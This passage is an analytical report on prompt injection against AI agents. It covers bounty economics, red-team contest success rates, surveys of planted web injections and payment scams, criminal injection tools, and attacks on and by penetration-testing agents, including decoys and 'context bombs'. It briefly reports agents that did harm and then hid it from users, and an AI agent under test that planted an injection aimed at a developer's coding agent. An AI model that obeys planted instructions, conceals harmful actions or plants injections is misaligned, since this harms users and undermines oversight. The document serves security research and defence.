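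Typical payments are much smaller. A few days after OpenAI's safety programme opened, Quinn, a writer for the Scottish technology site DIGIT, found that it had paid an average of $500 for two reports. That would buy less than four hours of work from the experts whom Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hired at $139 an hour. Two reports are too few to show what the programme pays in the long run, but a skilled attacker who wants a steady income would do better as a contractor.

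OpenAI pays far more for ordinary security flaws. In November, it raised the basic reward for critical flaws in its main products to as much as $30,000, and exceptional ones can earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so an injection that exposes a flaw in the surrounding software could earn many times more than one that only affects the model.

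### When attacks rarely succeed

In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, attackers broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but good attackers could usually break them within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much more robust since then, and that setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks a newcomer can still become competent without years of experience, but he says fewer people are now able and willing to do the work.

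As success rates fall, human testers need much more time to find each successful attack. The experts whom Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hired submitted about 20 attacks an hour. At the contest's 8.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, that pace would produce roughly 1.7 successes an hour. At the 0.5% rate against Claude Opus 4.5, it would produce about one every ten hours, and at 0.1%, about one every 50 hours. Experts should do better than the average contestant, but a team that needs thousands of examples to train a model can't get them this way.

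Showing that a model is robust also becomes expensive. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, testers need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 0.1%. At 20 attempts an hour, that takes 150 hours and costs about $21,000. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack they tried.

Old test sets are a cheap alternative, but good models now resist nearly all of their attacks. CAISI sees contests as one solution, because people adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold their contest regularly, with new scenarios and current models, and to publish updates every quarter.

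Developers also use automated attackers such as GPT-Red. In November, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was planning an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers.

When almost every attack fails, an automated attacker, like a human one, gets little indication of which attempts came close. Zhu and Yang (2026) address this in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* with a system called TrajRed, which compares the agent's tool calls with the steps that the attacker's goal would require. TrajRed scores an attack that moves the agent some of the way higher than one that has no effect, and learns from the difference. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. This scoring requires testers to know the attacker's goal and the steps towards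 it, which is easy to arrange in a simulation.

Partial credit is also useful to security teams, who would want to know how far an agent went in carrying out an attack. Most benchmarks record a failed attack even if the agent looks up the attacker's bank account and then stops before paying.

### Who gets to see the attacks

With ordinary software, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, the developer fixes it, and then both can talk about it. OpenAI follows this practice for flaws that get a CVE number, the standard public identifier. It reserves the number, tells the reporter, later publishes the entry, and credits the reporter on request.

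The practice works for a flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft could patch, but less well for an attack that exploits how models treat text in general, since the developer may never have a complete fix to announce. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often depend on probabilistic behaviour, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

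Dziemian and colleagues shared the attacks from their contest selectively:

- The participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open models.
- The British and American government institutes received everything.
- The public received the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

The published attacks are about 1% of the 8,648 successful ones. Researchers can ask for a model to be tested on a larger selection, but they don't see those attacks.

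The best argument for withholding the remaining attacks is that an attack that works on a strong model tends to work on other models too. Publishing one could endanger the users of a dozen products, whose developers couldn't all retrain their models in time. OpenAI similarly warns that red-teaming in general can give attackers techniques that are not yet widely known.

Withholding attacks also has drawbacks. Small developers and companies that build their own agents can't train against attacks they never receive, and outside researchers can't check the published results. The 95 public attacks are also a weak test, because Dziemian and colleagues chose them for failing on closed models. Any risk from publishing them falls on the people who run Qwen, many of whom run their own copies that nobody else can update for them.

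I think the case for withholding recent attacks is strong, but it weakens with time. Once developers have retrained their models, an old attack is less useful to criminals but can still help researchers understand why it worked. OpenAI published a demonstration of the resignation letter attack after using the attack to strengthen Atlas. The contest's organisers could likewise release attacks after a fixed delay, though people who still run old models would remain exposed.

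The government institutes can use the full dataset in the meantime because they don't sell a competing model. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests and to advise on later contests. It has also compared models from different developers and found DeepSeek's easier to hijack than the leading American ones.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Ahmad and colleagues define a model as the trained component and a system as the model together with its data, software and interfaces. Most published scores mainly describe the model, but a customer needs to know what an attacker could do to the system. The customer has often built part of that system by choosing the permissions and connecting the tools.

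A developer's bounty may not cover flaws that its customers introduce. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a month-long bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot for participants in a hacking event. It excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely and flaws caused by users' own settings. The exclusion is reasonable, because Microsoft can't redesign its customers' agents. But a company that connects an assistant to its payroll then has to find out for itself what a planted email could make the assistant do.

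Zhu and Yang recommend that organisations test the complete workflow before deploying it and measure usefulness at the same time. In their experiments, some weaker agents may have looked safe only because they weren't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. A company that chose such an agent for its low attack success rate might lose that protection when it upgraded to a more capable model.

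Zhu and Yang also use the harmful sequences that TrajRed finds to build a monitor, TrajGuard, which intervenes when a working agent's behaviour starts to resemble one of them. TrajGuard cut the success rate of every tested attack method to nearly zero without making the agent less useful. An attacker who adapts to the monitor might do better, as adaptive attackers did against the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

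OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. For the email assistant, testers would assume that the stranger's message had fooled the model and check whether the mail software would forward private messages to an outside address.

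This kind of test doesn't require a successful injection, so it remains practical even when a model resists thousands of attempts. The company should repeat it whenever it gives the agent another tool or account, since each one can add to what a successful attacker could do. Individual users can also add to what an attacker could do by logging the agent in to an account, such as their bank's, even though the model is the same. OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas agent logged out whenever a task doesn't require their accounts.

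## What are attackers doing to deployed agents?

Public websites carry thousands of instructions written for AI systems. Most come from the people who run the sites, and many just ask for nonsense or tell crawlers to keep out. Fraudsters have also built pages to make agents pay them, and sellers on underground forums offer tools that write injections. Researchers can usually see the planted instructions, but rarely whether an agent obeyed them.

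Planted text, detected attempts, successful compromises and measured losses are easy to confuse. Planted text is an instruction on a page, whether or not an agent ever reads it. A detected attempt is an injection that reached a monitored system. In a successful compromise, the agent followed the planted instruction. A measured loss is the money or data lost as a result.

### Planted text on the public web

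The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, partly by hand, because tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, spread across 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

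The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table sorts all 15,387 instances by purpose, and some have more than one purpose.

| What the text tries to do | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the reader's work, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors, often by asking for a telltale reply | 3,096 |
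| Override earlier instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

Only four of the 13 instances in the last row ask for secrets other than a system prompt. The first row includes 157 instances that contain destructive commands, such as a command to delete a database.

Many of the requests for nonsense are probably defensive, although Khodayari and colleagues class them as offensive. In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 80.6% of the instructions. People with content on someone else's platform, such as job advertisers, planted 17.6%, and commenters planted 1.8%. A site owner who tells a crawler to output random numbers is more likely to be annoyed with AI companies than to be attacking anyone's assistant. The commenters most resemble the stranger in the inbox example, and they left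 220 instructions across 1.2 billion addresses.

People also copy injections from one another. Only 54 wordings make up 95% of the collection, and the most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The 15,387 instances therefore reflect far fewer independent decisions to plant an injection. About two-thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already carried one, so the instances did not all appear in a recent wave.

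To test whether models follow such text, the researchers took 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed commercial models and 4.2% for small open ones. It reached 8% when small models received the page as plain text, probably because removing the page's code also removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. Some of the low rates for the other formats are misleading because the full page code was often too long for a model to process, so the run failed before the model could respond to the injection.

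The test covered only summarising, and the model had no tools to misuse, so it doesn't measure how often a working agent would make a payment or delete something. The results do suggest that most injections planted so far would fail against a good model.

Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections and published its results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and then had people review the results. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

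Google found that a small number of the malicious pages were designed to steal data, and the example it published came from a website author running an experiment. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, including ones using the data theft methods that researchers published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale, but it expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

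Both crawls have the same gaps. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, most social media, and all private email, calendars and code. A search for known phrases misses new wordings and most other languages. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give the crawler a clean page. These methods can therefore find amateurs who reuse a well-known phrase in public, but they often miss careful criminals.

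### Jokes, experiments and fraud

Security companies start from what their products and threat researchers find, so their evidence is closer to what real attackers do. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases of planted text on live websites, along with one scam it had first reported in December. The scam page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. The page was clearly a real attempt at fraud, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

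Across all of Unit 42's detections, attackers most commonly aimed to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) or get past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages are based on.

Unit 42's severity ratings can also mislead. It has limited information about which injections succeed, so it rates each one by what it instructs an agent to do. A hidden instruction to delete a database is rated "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever visits the page. Unit 42 also rated as "critical" a personal website's copyright notice that includes a request for a company's contact details.

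Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for common trigger phrases. He writes that every case ends with an agent taking a real action but doesn't identify any agent that did. Several of the payloads look like jokes or protests. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly, and a third is in a code comment that its author labelled "AI funnies". A fourth uses the vocabulary of a hacking puzzle.

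One of Sewani's more serious cases, a page that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, is on a site that is also in Unit 42's collection. Unit 42 also lists a page selling running shoes that appeared again in a July report by a third company, Zscaler. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count some sites twice.

Some planted injections come from research. For *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a researcher put invisible instructions on pages of their own website for 11 days in April, asking visiting agents to contact an address that logged them. A scanner would have trouble telling those pages from a criminal's. In another case, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing hid an injection in an issue report on a software project, aimed at the developer's coding agent. According to SC Media, the agent under test had wrongly inferred that the developer's projects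 would lead it to its target in the exercise. The developer found the injection himself.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's July 2026 report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two operations that look like fraud. In the first, a site poses as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its operators use search-engine tricks to reach agents looking for help with a coding problem. Hidden text presents buying a $3 licence as a routine step towards fixing an error. The page accepts cards and cryptocurrency, and displays a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment. Zscaler traced ten GitHub projects, all under one account name, to similar sites.

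Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it on 26 models. The agent made a payment when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was at stake. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had told the agent to work independently, so the test shows what a badly restricted agent might do. Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact", but it tested only its own agent.

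The second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contains hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first as the official DeBank site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A search assistant that made this mistake would recommend the scam site to a user, but the scam would work only if the user was also deceived.

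Later accounts claimed more than Zscaler did. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, states that the attacks caused financial losses. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report contains no such finding. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the payments were larger than the amount demanded on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Human visitors to the page also see the demand, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

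The small price may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could escape fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit, though this is a guess about the criminals' reasoning. Victims might also never complain about such a small loss.

### Attempts that reached a monitored system

Detections of long malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). In May, they approached 1% of the prompts the security company observed.

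Check Point's publicity turned this into a stronger claim. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports in its headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold. Check Point measured payload length and inferred the rise because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents or target agents. This is a reasonable hint, but a user who pastes a long jailbreak into a chatbot could produce the same signal. Customers may also have run more long documents through their AI systems in May than in March.

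A share of 1% is more than a thousand times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found planted text. The two figures must measure very different things, and much of what Check Point detects probably never came from a web page. Check Point's figure also leaves out the attacks that its product missed, and a detection shows only that the product recognised something, not that an attack would have worked.

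*OllamaDrama* (2026) recorded what strangers did to decoy servers running language models on the open internet. Some tried to get credentials out of the model by prompt injection. Others went after cloud tokens and login keys through ordinary flaws in the server software, or used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. A single campaign often combined several methods. The study shows that real attackers use prompt injection alongside other techniques, but it is weak evidence about attacks on an assistant with access to somebody's mailbox, which is a different target from an unprotected model server.

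Criminals also use injection in ordinary phishing. A May 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research describes phishing campaigns whose emails contain invisible text meant to get them past AI-powered filters. The injection only has to make the filter misjudge one message, and the intended victim is still the person who opens the email.

### Tools for sale

In August 2026, several outlets reported that criminals were selling prompt injection tools. Cybersecurity Dive and Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) both drew on *Notes from Underground*, which the email security company Proofpoint had published in July after watching closed criminal forums.

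The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. Sellers also plan to put injections into online advertisements. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF examples as the seller intends.

For comparison, $150 would buy little more than an hour of work from the experts whom Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hired. At that price, a subscriber is probably getting a package of known tricks, not attacks tuned against a current model. Proofpoint reports no sales figures or victims. Rapid7, another security company, notes that outsiders have rarely been able to verify what criminal AI products can do. Rapid7 was writing about chatbots for criminals, but buyers of injection tools have the same problem.

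Demand for expertise does seem to be growing. Sophos, which also monitors these forums, has seen more offers since January to hire or team up with AI specialists, including advertisements for prompt engineers. But these specialists mostly help criminals use AI rather than attack other people's agents.

### How difficulty shapes the choice of target

The clearest pattern is that attackers plant one text and wait for many agents to read it. All the web cases work this way, and attackers often reuse the same few wordings, which keeps the effort low. This approach makes sense if each agent has only a small chance of obeying, but no attacker has explained his reasons, and a web page reaches many agents whatever the attacker intends.

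At $3 per payment, a criminal has to collect 50 payments a month just to cover a $150 subscription. If one agent in 100 paid after reading the page, 5,000 agents would have to read it each month. That may be feasible for a page near the top of the search results, but the income would still be modest. A criminal using the $5,000 page needs only one success, but the agent must have permission to spend that much.

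There is much less evidence that attackers seek out weak models. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 injections in page headers, a part of a web page's response that visitors don't see. Of these, 19 used a label naming ChatGPT and another 19 used one naming OpenAI, while nearly all the rest addressed AI systems in general. An attacker who plants text on a public page can't choose which model reads it, but may not need to, because the weaker models will be the ones that follow it. An attacker who targets one company's assistant would have more reason to find out which model it runs on, but researchers can't observe that by crawling the web.

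The payment pages are aimed at powerful agents, since their text is useless against an agent that can't pay. So are the planted commands to delete files, which only work on an agent with permission to delete them. We can only infer that attackers look for particular organisations whose agents have too many permissions.

Software projects are a documented target. The fake Python documentation and its GitHub projects were meant for coding agents to find. These agents often have access to a command line and a reason to follow instructions in documentation. Check Point Research also reports that attackers now rely on "a planted configuration file" that an agent loads and trusts in every session. In context, the attackers seem to be planting these files in their own copies of commercial agents to make them help with crimes. Researchers have shown that similar files could be used against a victim,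 but Check Point's finding is not evidence that criminals are doing so.

Many criminals still don't attack agents. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July covers the hidden web instructions, but also shared Claude chats that lured people into installing a password stealer, intruders who abused Microsoft Teams and a remote-help program, and a malicious software package. Check Point Research describes a single operator who used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Someone who can manipulate a model can evidently use it for conventional intrusions too.

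Proofpoint speculates that criminals have had little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. This fits the record, but nobody has published a comparison of what criminals earn per hour from phishing and from prompt injection, which would test the explanation.

### Two readings of the missing losses

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an agent followed planted instructions. The reports are surveys of web pages, prompts, decoys and forums, and a victim or a police investigation would be more likely to reveal a confirmed theft. The lack of identified victims is therefore weak evidence about how many thefts have occurred.

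Confirmed losses are rare, possibly because attackers find the attack unattractive or because the defences are good. Most of the planted text is crude, commercial models rarely follow it, and Google found little sign of the stronger methods that researchers had already published. In Irarrázaval's informal test, about 6,000 emails failed to make an assistant reveal a secret.

If criminals have stayed away because few agents could reach anything worth stealing, attacks should increase as people connect agents to their bank accounts and company files. If good defences have kept them away, wider access would matter less. Google leans towards the first explanation. It says attackers used to find injection exotic and difficult, and even a compromised system often couldn't carry out their instructions reliably. It expects more capable agents and cheaper automated attacks to change this.

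On the other reading, successful attacks are happening and people don't notice them. Contest participants often got an agent to do harm and then report to its user without mentioning it. A $3 software licence looks ordinary on a card statement, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A company that keeps no searchable record of its agents' tool calls can't check later for attacks it missed.

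This second reading is hard to refute because its supporters can count a lack of evidence in its favour. It is also more convincing for some losses than for others. Someone whose agent sends $5,000 to a stranger will usually notice, and so will a company whose database disappears, even if neither identifies an injection as the cause. Small payments, biased recommendations and quiet copying of data could go undetected for much longer, so if many successful attacks are hidden, most are probably of these kinds.

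The evidence is strongest for the public web, where it supports the first reading fairly well, since most planted text up to early 2026 was amateurish and little of it was criminal. Private mailboxes, calendars and company documents have the weakest evidence because crawlers can't inspect them, though a stranger can often reach them with a single message. The tools that Proofpoint found for sale mostly target those places.

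## What happens when the security tester is itself an agent?

AI agents now carry out penetration tests, in which a company authorises someone to try to break into its systems. Intruders use similar agents. Roh, Ryu and colleagues report in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) that ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework, came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it in real intrusions by late August. Intruders also seem to be using AI for more serious work. Among the attackers that Anthropic studied, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second.

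An agent that tests or attacks a system has to read text that the system's owner controls. A malicious owner can plant a prompt injection in that text to hijack an honest tester's agent. Honest owners can use the same technique to disrupt an intruder's agent.

### Why the agent can't ignore its target

Nearly everything a penetration-testing agent reads comes from its target, including web pages, error messages and file listings. The agent has to act on what it finds, for example by trying a password left in a file, whereas an email assistant can summarise a message without doing anything the message asks. Designs that fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text don't suit penetration testing, because each step depends on the last response. The agent usually also has a command line and instructions to exploit weaknesses, so running a strange command looks less unusual than it would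 for an email assistant.

### Hijacking the tester

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a hostile target could use prompt injection against CAI, an open-source framework for security-testing agents. They had CAI examine web servers that returned injected instructions. These instructions were usually meant to make the agent run a command that would give the server's owner control of the tester's machine. In one case, the agent sent its own settings, including a secret key, to the server.

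Each of 14 variants of the attack was tried ten times against unprotected agents, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded, taking about 20 seconds on average. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, because every variant worked at least once. CAI had labelled the server's responses as data, but the agent still followed the instructions in them. In one demonstration, it treated a disguised command as evidence of the weakness it was looking for.

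Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection:

- The agent works in an isolated container, so a hijacked agent has less to damage.
- The tool that fetches web pages looks for known signs of injection and marks the rest as data.
- The software refuses to save scripts that contain certain disguised commands.
- Further checks, some of which use a language model, examine what goes into the agent and what comes out.

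With the protections on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the delay averaged only 12 milliseconds. But the protections had been built to stop these same attacks, and several of the checks look for specific patterns, so an attacker who adapted to them would probably do better. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the defence fragile. They also tested only one framework, so 91.4% is not an estimate for security-testing agents in general.

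The container is the most dependable layer because it doesn't have to detect an attack, though a flaw in its software could let one escape. It also can't protect a key the agent needs inside it. A tester can reduce the damage by giving the agent a temporary key with a spending limit and keeping other clients' data off the machine.

### Mantis and the first defensive injections

The defensive use of injection dates from October 2024, when Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented a system called Mantis in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. The same month, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* proposed a similar defence that would reach the agent as early in its attack as possible.

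Mantis runs fake services with obvious weaknesses next to a company's real ones. It injects its main instructions only after a visitor has exploited a fake service, which is good evidence of bad intent. Pasquini and colleagues also found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress. The injected text is invisible to a person using an ordinary browser or terminal.

In passive mode, the instructions lead the agent into an endless, useless search that runs up its owner's bill. In active mode, they get the agent to open its own machine to the defender. With Mantis, the attack failed and the sabotage worked more than 95% of the time. The attackers were research agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

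Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy resources that raise an alert when someone touches them. In July 2026, its researchers put a forbidden request inside a canary, meant to trigger the attacking model's safety guardrails (*Context Bombs*, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) explains that the model responds to the request by shutting down.

Across 152 runs with five models, the rate at which the agent gained full administrative control fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero. Finding text that worked took many attempts. Text that makes a model refuse when given alone mostly failed in the middle of an attack, when the prompt already held tens of thousands of other tokens.

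### The study behind the 91%

In October, Townsend (2026) reported in SecurityWeek's *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that deceptive prompts had cut attack success by up to 91%. The figure comes from Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), which covers 773 simulated attacks by seven models. Despite the shared name, most of the new "context bombs" mislead the agent with false information or give it pointless work, rather than trying to trigger a refusal.

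Each agent started with a low-privilege account in a simulated company on Amazon's cloud service and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. The baseline already contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit added nine kinds of decoy, first one at a time and then all together, with about ten runs per model in each set-up. It excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so those don't count as successes for the defence.

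With all nine decoys in place, the average number of objectives the agent reached per run fell 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs in which it reached at least one objective fell less, from 99% (70 of 71) to 19% (13 of 70). The second measure matters more to a company that would suffer badly from a single theft.

| Model | Runs reaching an objective, canaries only | With all nine decoys added |
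|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GLM | All | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's Astra | All | 8 of 10 |

The decoys also raised what attackers spent on models per objective achieved from $1.33 to $31.10, about 23-fold, for the six models with complete cost records. Most of the rise came from the drop in successes, since spending per run seems to have only roughly doubled. Even $31 is less than the experts hired by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues earned in 15 minutes. It would hardly deter someone who expects to steal valuable data, and Tracebit agrees that preventing the theft matters more than raising the attacker's costs.

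Slowing the agent down may be more useful to the defender. Within five minutes, agents reached an objective in 41 of the 71 baseline runs and in none of the 70 runs with all nine decoys. A security team that responds to the first alert could use the delay to shut the intruder out. But a delay alone doesn't stop an attack. With one decoy, GLM took nearly eight times as long to reach its first objective but still reached it in all ten runs.

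Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results and built the test environment itself. It reports that during development, agents sometimes noticed that the cloud service was fake, and the scoring software missed some successful attacks. The comparison with a matched baseline makes the large effects hard to dismiss, but they might be smaller in a real company's network.

### Will attackers' agents stop falling for it?

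Intruders use many of the same models as everyone else, so training that protects a customer's assistant from injection also protects an intruder's agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) makes this point about defences that rely on prompt injection, and adds that some attacking agents can recognise and skip decoys. The success of Mantis, one such defence, in 2024 is therefore only weak evidence that it would work against an agent running on GPT-6 Astra.

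False information should be a more reliable defence against an attacking agent than injected commands, because an agent can refuse every instruction on a server and still waste an hour on a worthless file. The ambiguity that makes it hard to protect an email assistant from a false claim of approval helps the defender here. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 study, introduced 15 defensive techniques, most of which don't rely on injection, and protected all 11 of its test machines.

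A model with better judgement can still defeat a decoy. Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, though it spent 81 minutes per run instead of 9 and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Its cost per objective rose from about $2.30 to $20, less than half the average increase. One decoy, a fake document that warned agents off the real targets, reduced successful runs by the four weakest models in the table from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Yet Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* notes that Astra reached objectives sooner when that document was present. The document had to mention the real targets to steer agents away from them, which may have helped a model that didn't accept the warning.

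Attackers can also run several agents at once. If each run has a 30% chance of success, as with Opus, and the runs are independent, five runs have an 83% chance of at least one success. Five runs would also set off more alerts than one.

Defences that trigger a refusal have a different weakness, because an attacker can use an "abliterated" model, an open model modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a new decoy that stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and its abliterated counterpart without needing a refusal. Across 82 attacks, the model gained administrative control in 20.5% of runs in its original form and 2.3% when abliterated. Removing the refusals apparently made it a worse attacker. This is encouraging for defenders, but the result comes from one fairly small model, and the 2.3% probably represents a single success.

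Agents sometimes attack a trap even after recognising it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, describes research by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red-teamers. According to the company's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page, the models fell for deception 78.5% of the time and the people 37%. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it about 73% of the time. Roh and colleagues describe the research as questionnaire-based, so the rates may differ in a live attack. Developers could also train models not to attack traps they recognise, and Tracebit expects its own findings to enter models' training data soon.

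### Decoys that only have to be touched

A decoy can be useful even if it fools the agent only once. Roh and colleagues used decoys to identify attackers and redirect them to a copy of the application that held no real secrets. Before any attack, a language model read the application's code and planned where to put the decoys. When a visitor touched a decoy or sent a recognisable attack to a likely weak point, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to the copy.

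On 40 tasks based on real software flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application 26 times without the defence and 5 times with it. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, went from 20 successes to none, though only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks not used to design the defence, it went from 15 successes to none. These attackers had been told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

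In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy. The defence redirected the attack but did not make the application harder to break, so requests that arrive before the router identifies the attacker remain dangerous. The experiment also made returning visitors easy to recognise, whereas a real intruder could change addresses and appear to be a new visitor.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* supports the use of decoys for detection. ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs, usually within five minutes.

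It is less clear how much decoys add to ordinary security. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a small model against a server that leaked a working key. The agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. It stole them in none of 20 sessions after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in none when he replaced the leak with a decoy key. The decoy prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 sessions. In an earlier trial, where the leak was still open, another small model took the real key and never touched the decoys beside it.

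Twenty sessions with one small model can't rule out a modest benefit. The result still suggests that a company should first repair the weaknesses it knows about. Decoys are more valuable against flaws it hasn't found, but Ghifiardi's main experiment didn't test that case.

### Authorised testers and harmless visitors

A company hires a penetration tester to find its real weaknesses, but if a decoy persuades the tester's agent to give up, the report could miss them. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 defended tasks that Roh and colleagues ran, and a client might spend days investigating such a finding. Moving the agent to a copy of the system does less harm to the test, because a flaw in the copy will usually exist in the original too.

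The client and the tester can avoid much of this by agreeing on the decoys in advance. They can run one test with the decoys off to find what needs repair, and a second with them on to measure how quickly the security team notices an intruder. The people supervising the agent can know about the decoys without mentioning them in its prompt.

Harmless agents are harder to plan for because they may explore more widely than their tasks require, and decoys usually rely on legitimate users having no reason to touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy key, used the decoy instead and lost its access. In another, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block he used.

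Text that triggers refusals could also stop a company's own agents. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use, and argues that an agent fixing a specific problem is less likely than an intruder to read every stored secret. The text could still stop a customer's or supplier's agent that runs on a different model.

### Striking back

Pasquini and colleagues used the active mode of Mantis only in isolated environments and acknowledged that "hacking back" raises legal and ethical concerns. *Say Shibboleth* describes such methods as not generally applicable for the same reason.

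A counterattack could damage another victim's machine, because intruders often work through computers they have already broken into. It could also hit an authorised tester whose laptop holds other clients' data. Exploiting a decoy is good evidence of an attack, but it doesn't show who is attacking or whether they have permission. Whatever local law allows, an automatic system can't settle those questions in the seconds before it acts.

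As Pasquini and colleagues point out, striking back may also achieve little against a careful intruder, who can run the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside. Stalling the agent on the defender's own machines avoids breaking into anyone else's, but someone has to pay for every token the trapped agent processes, and that could be an innocent party.
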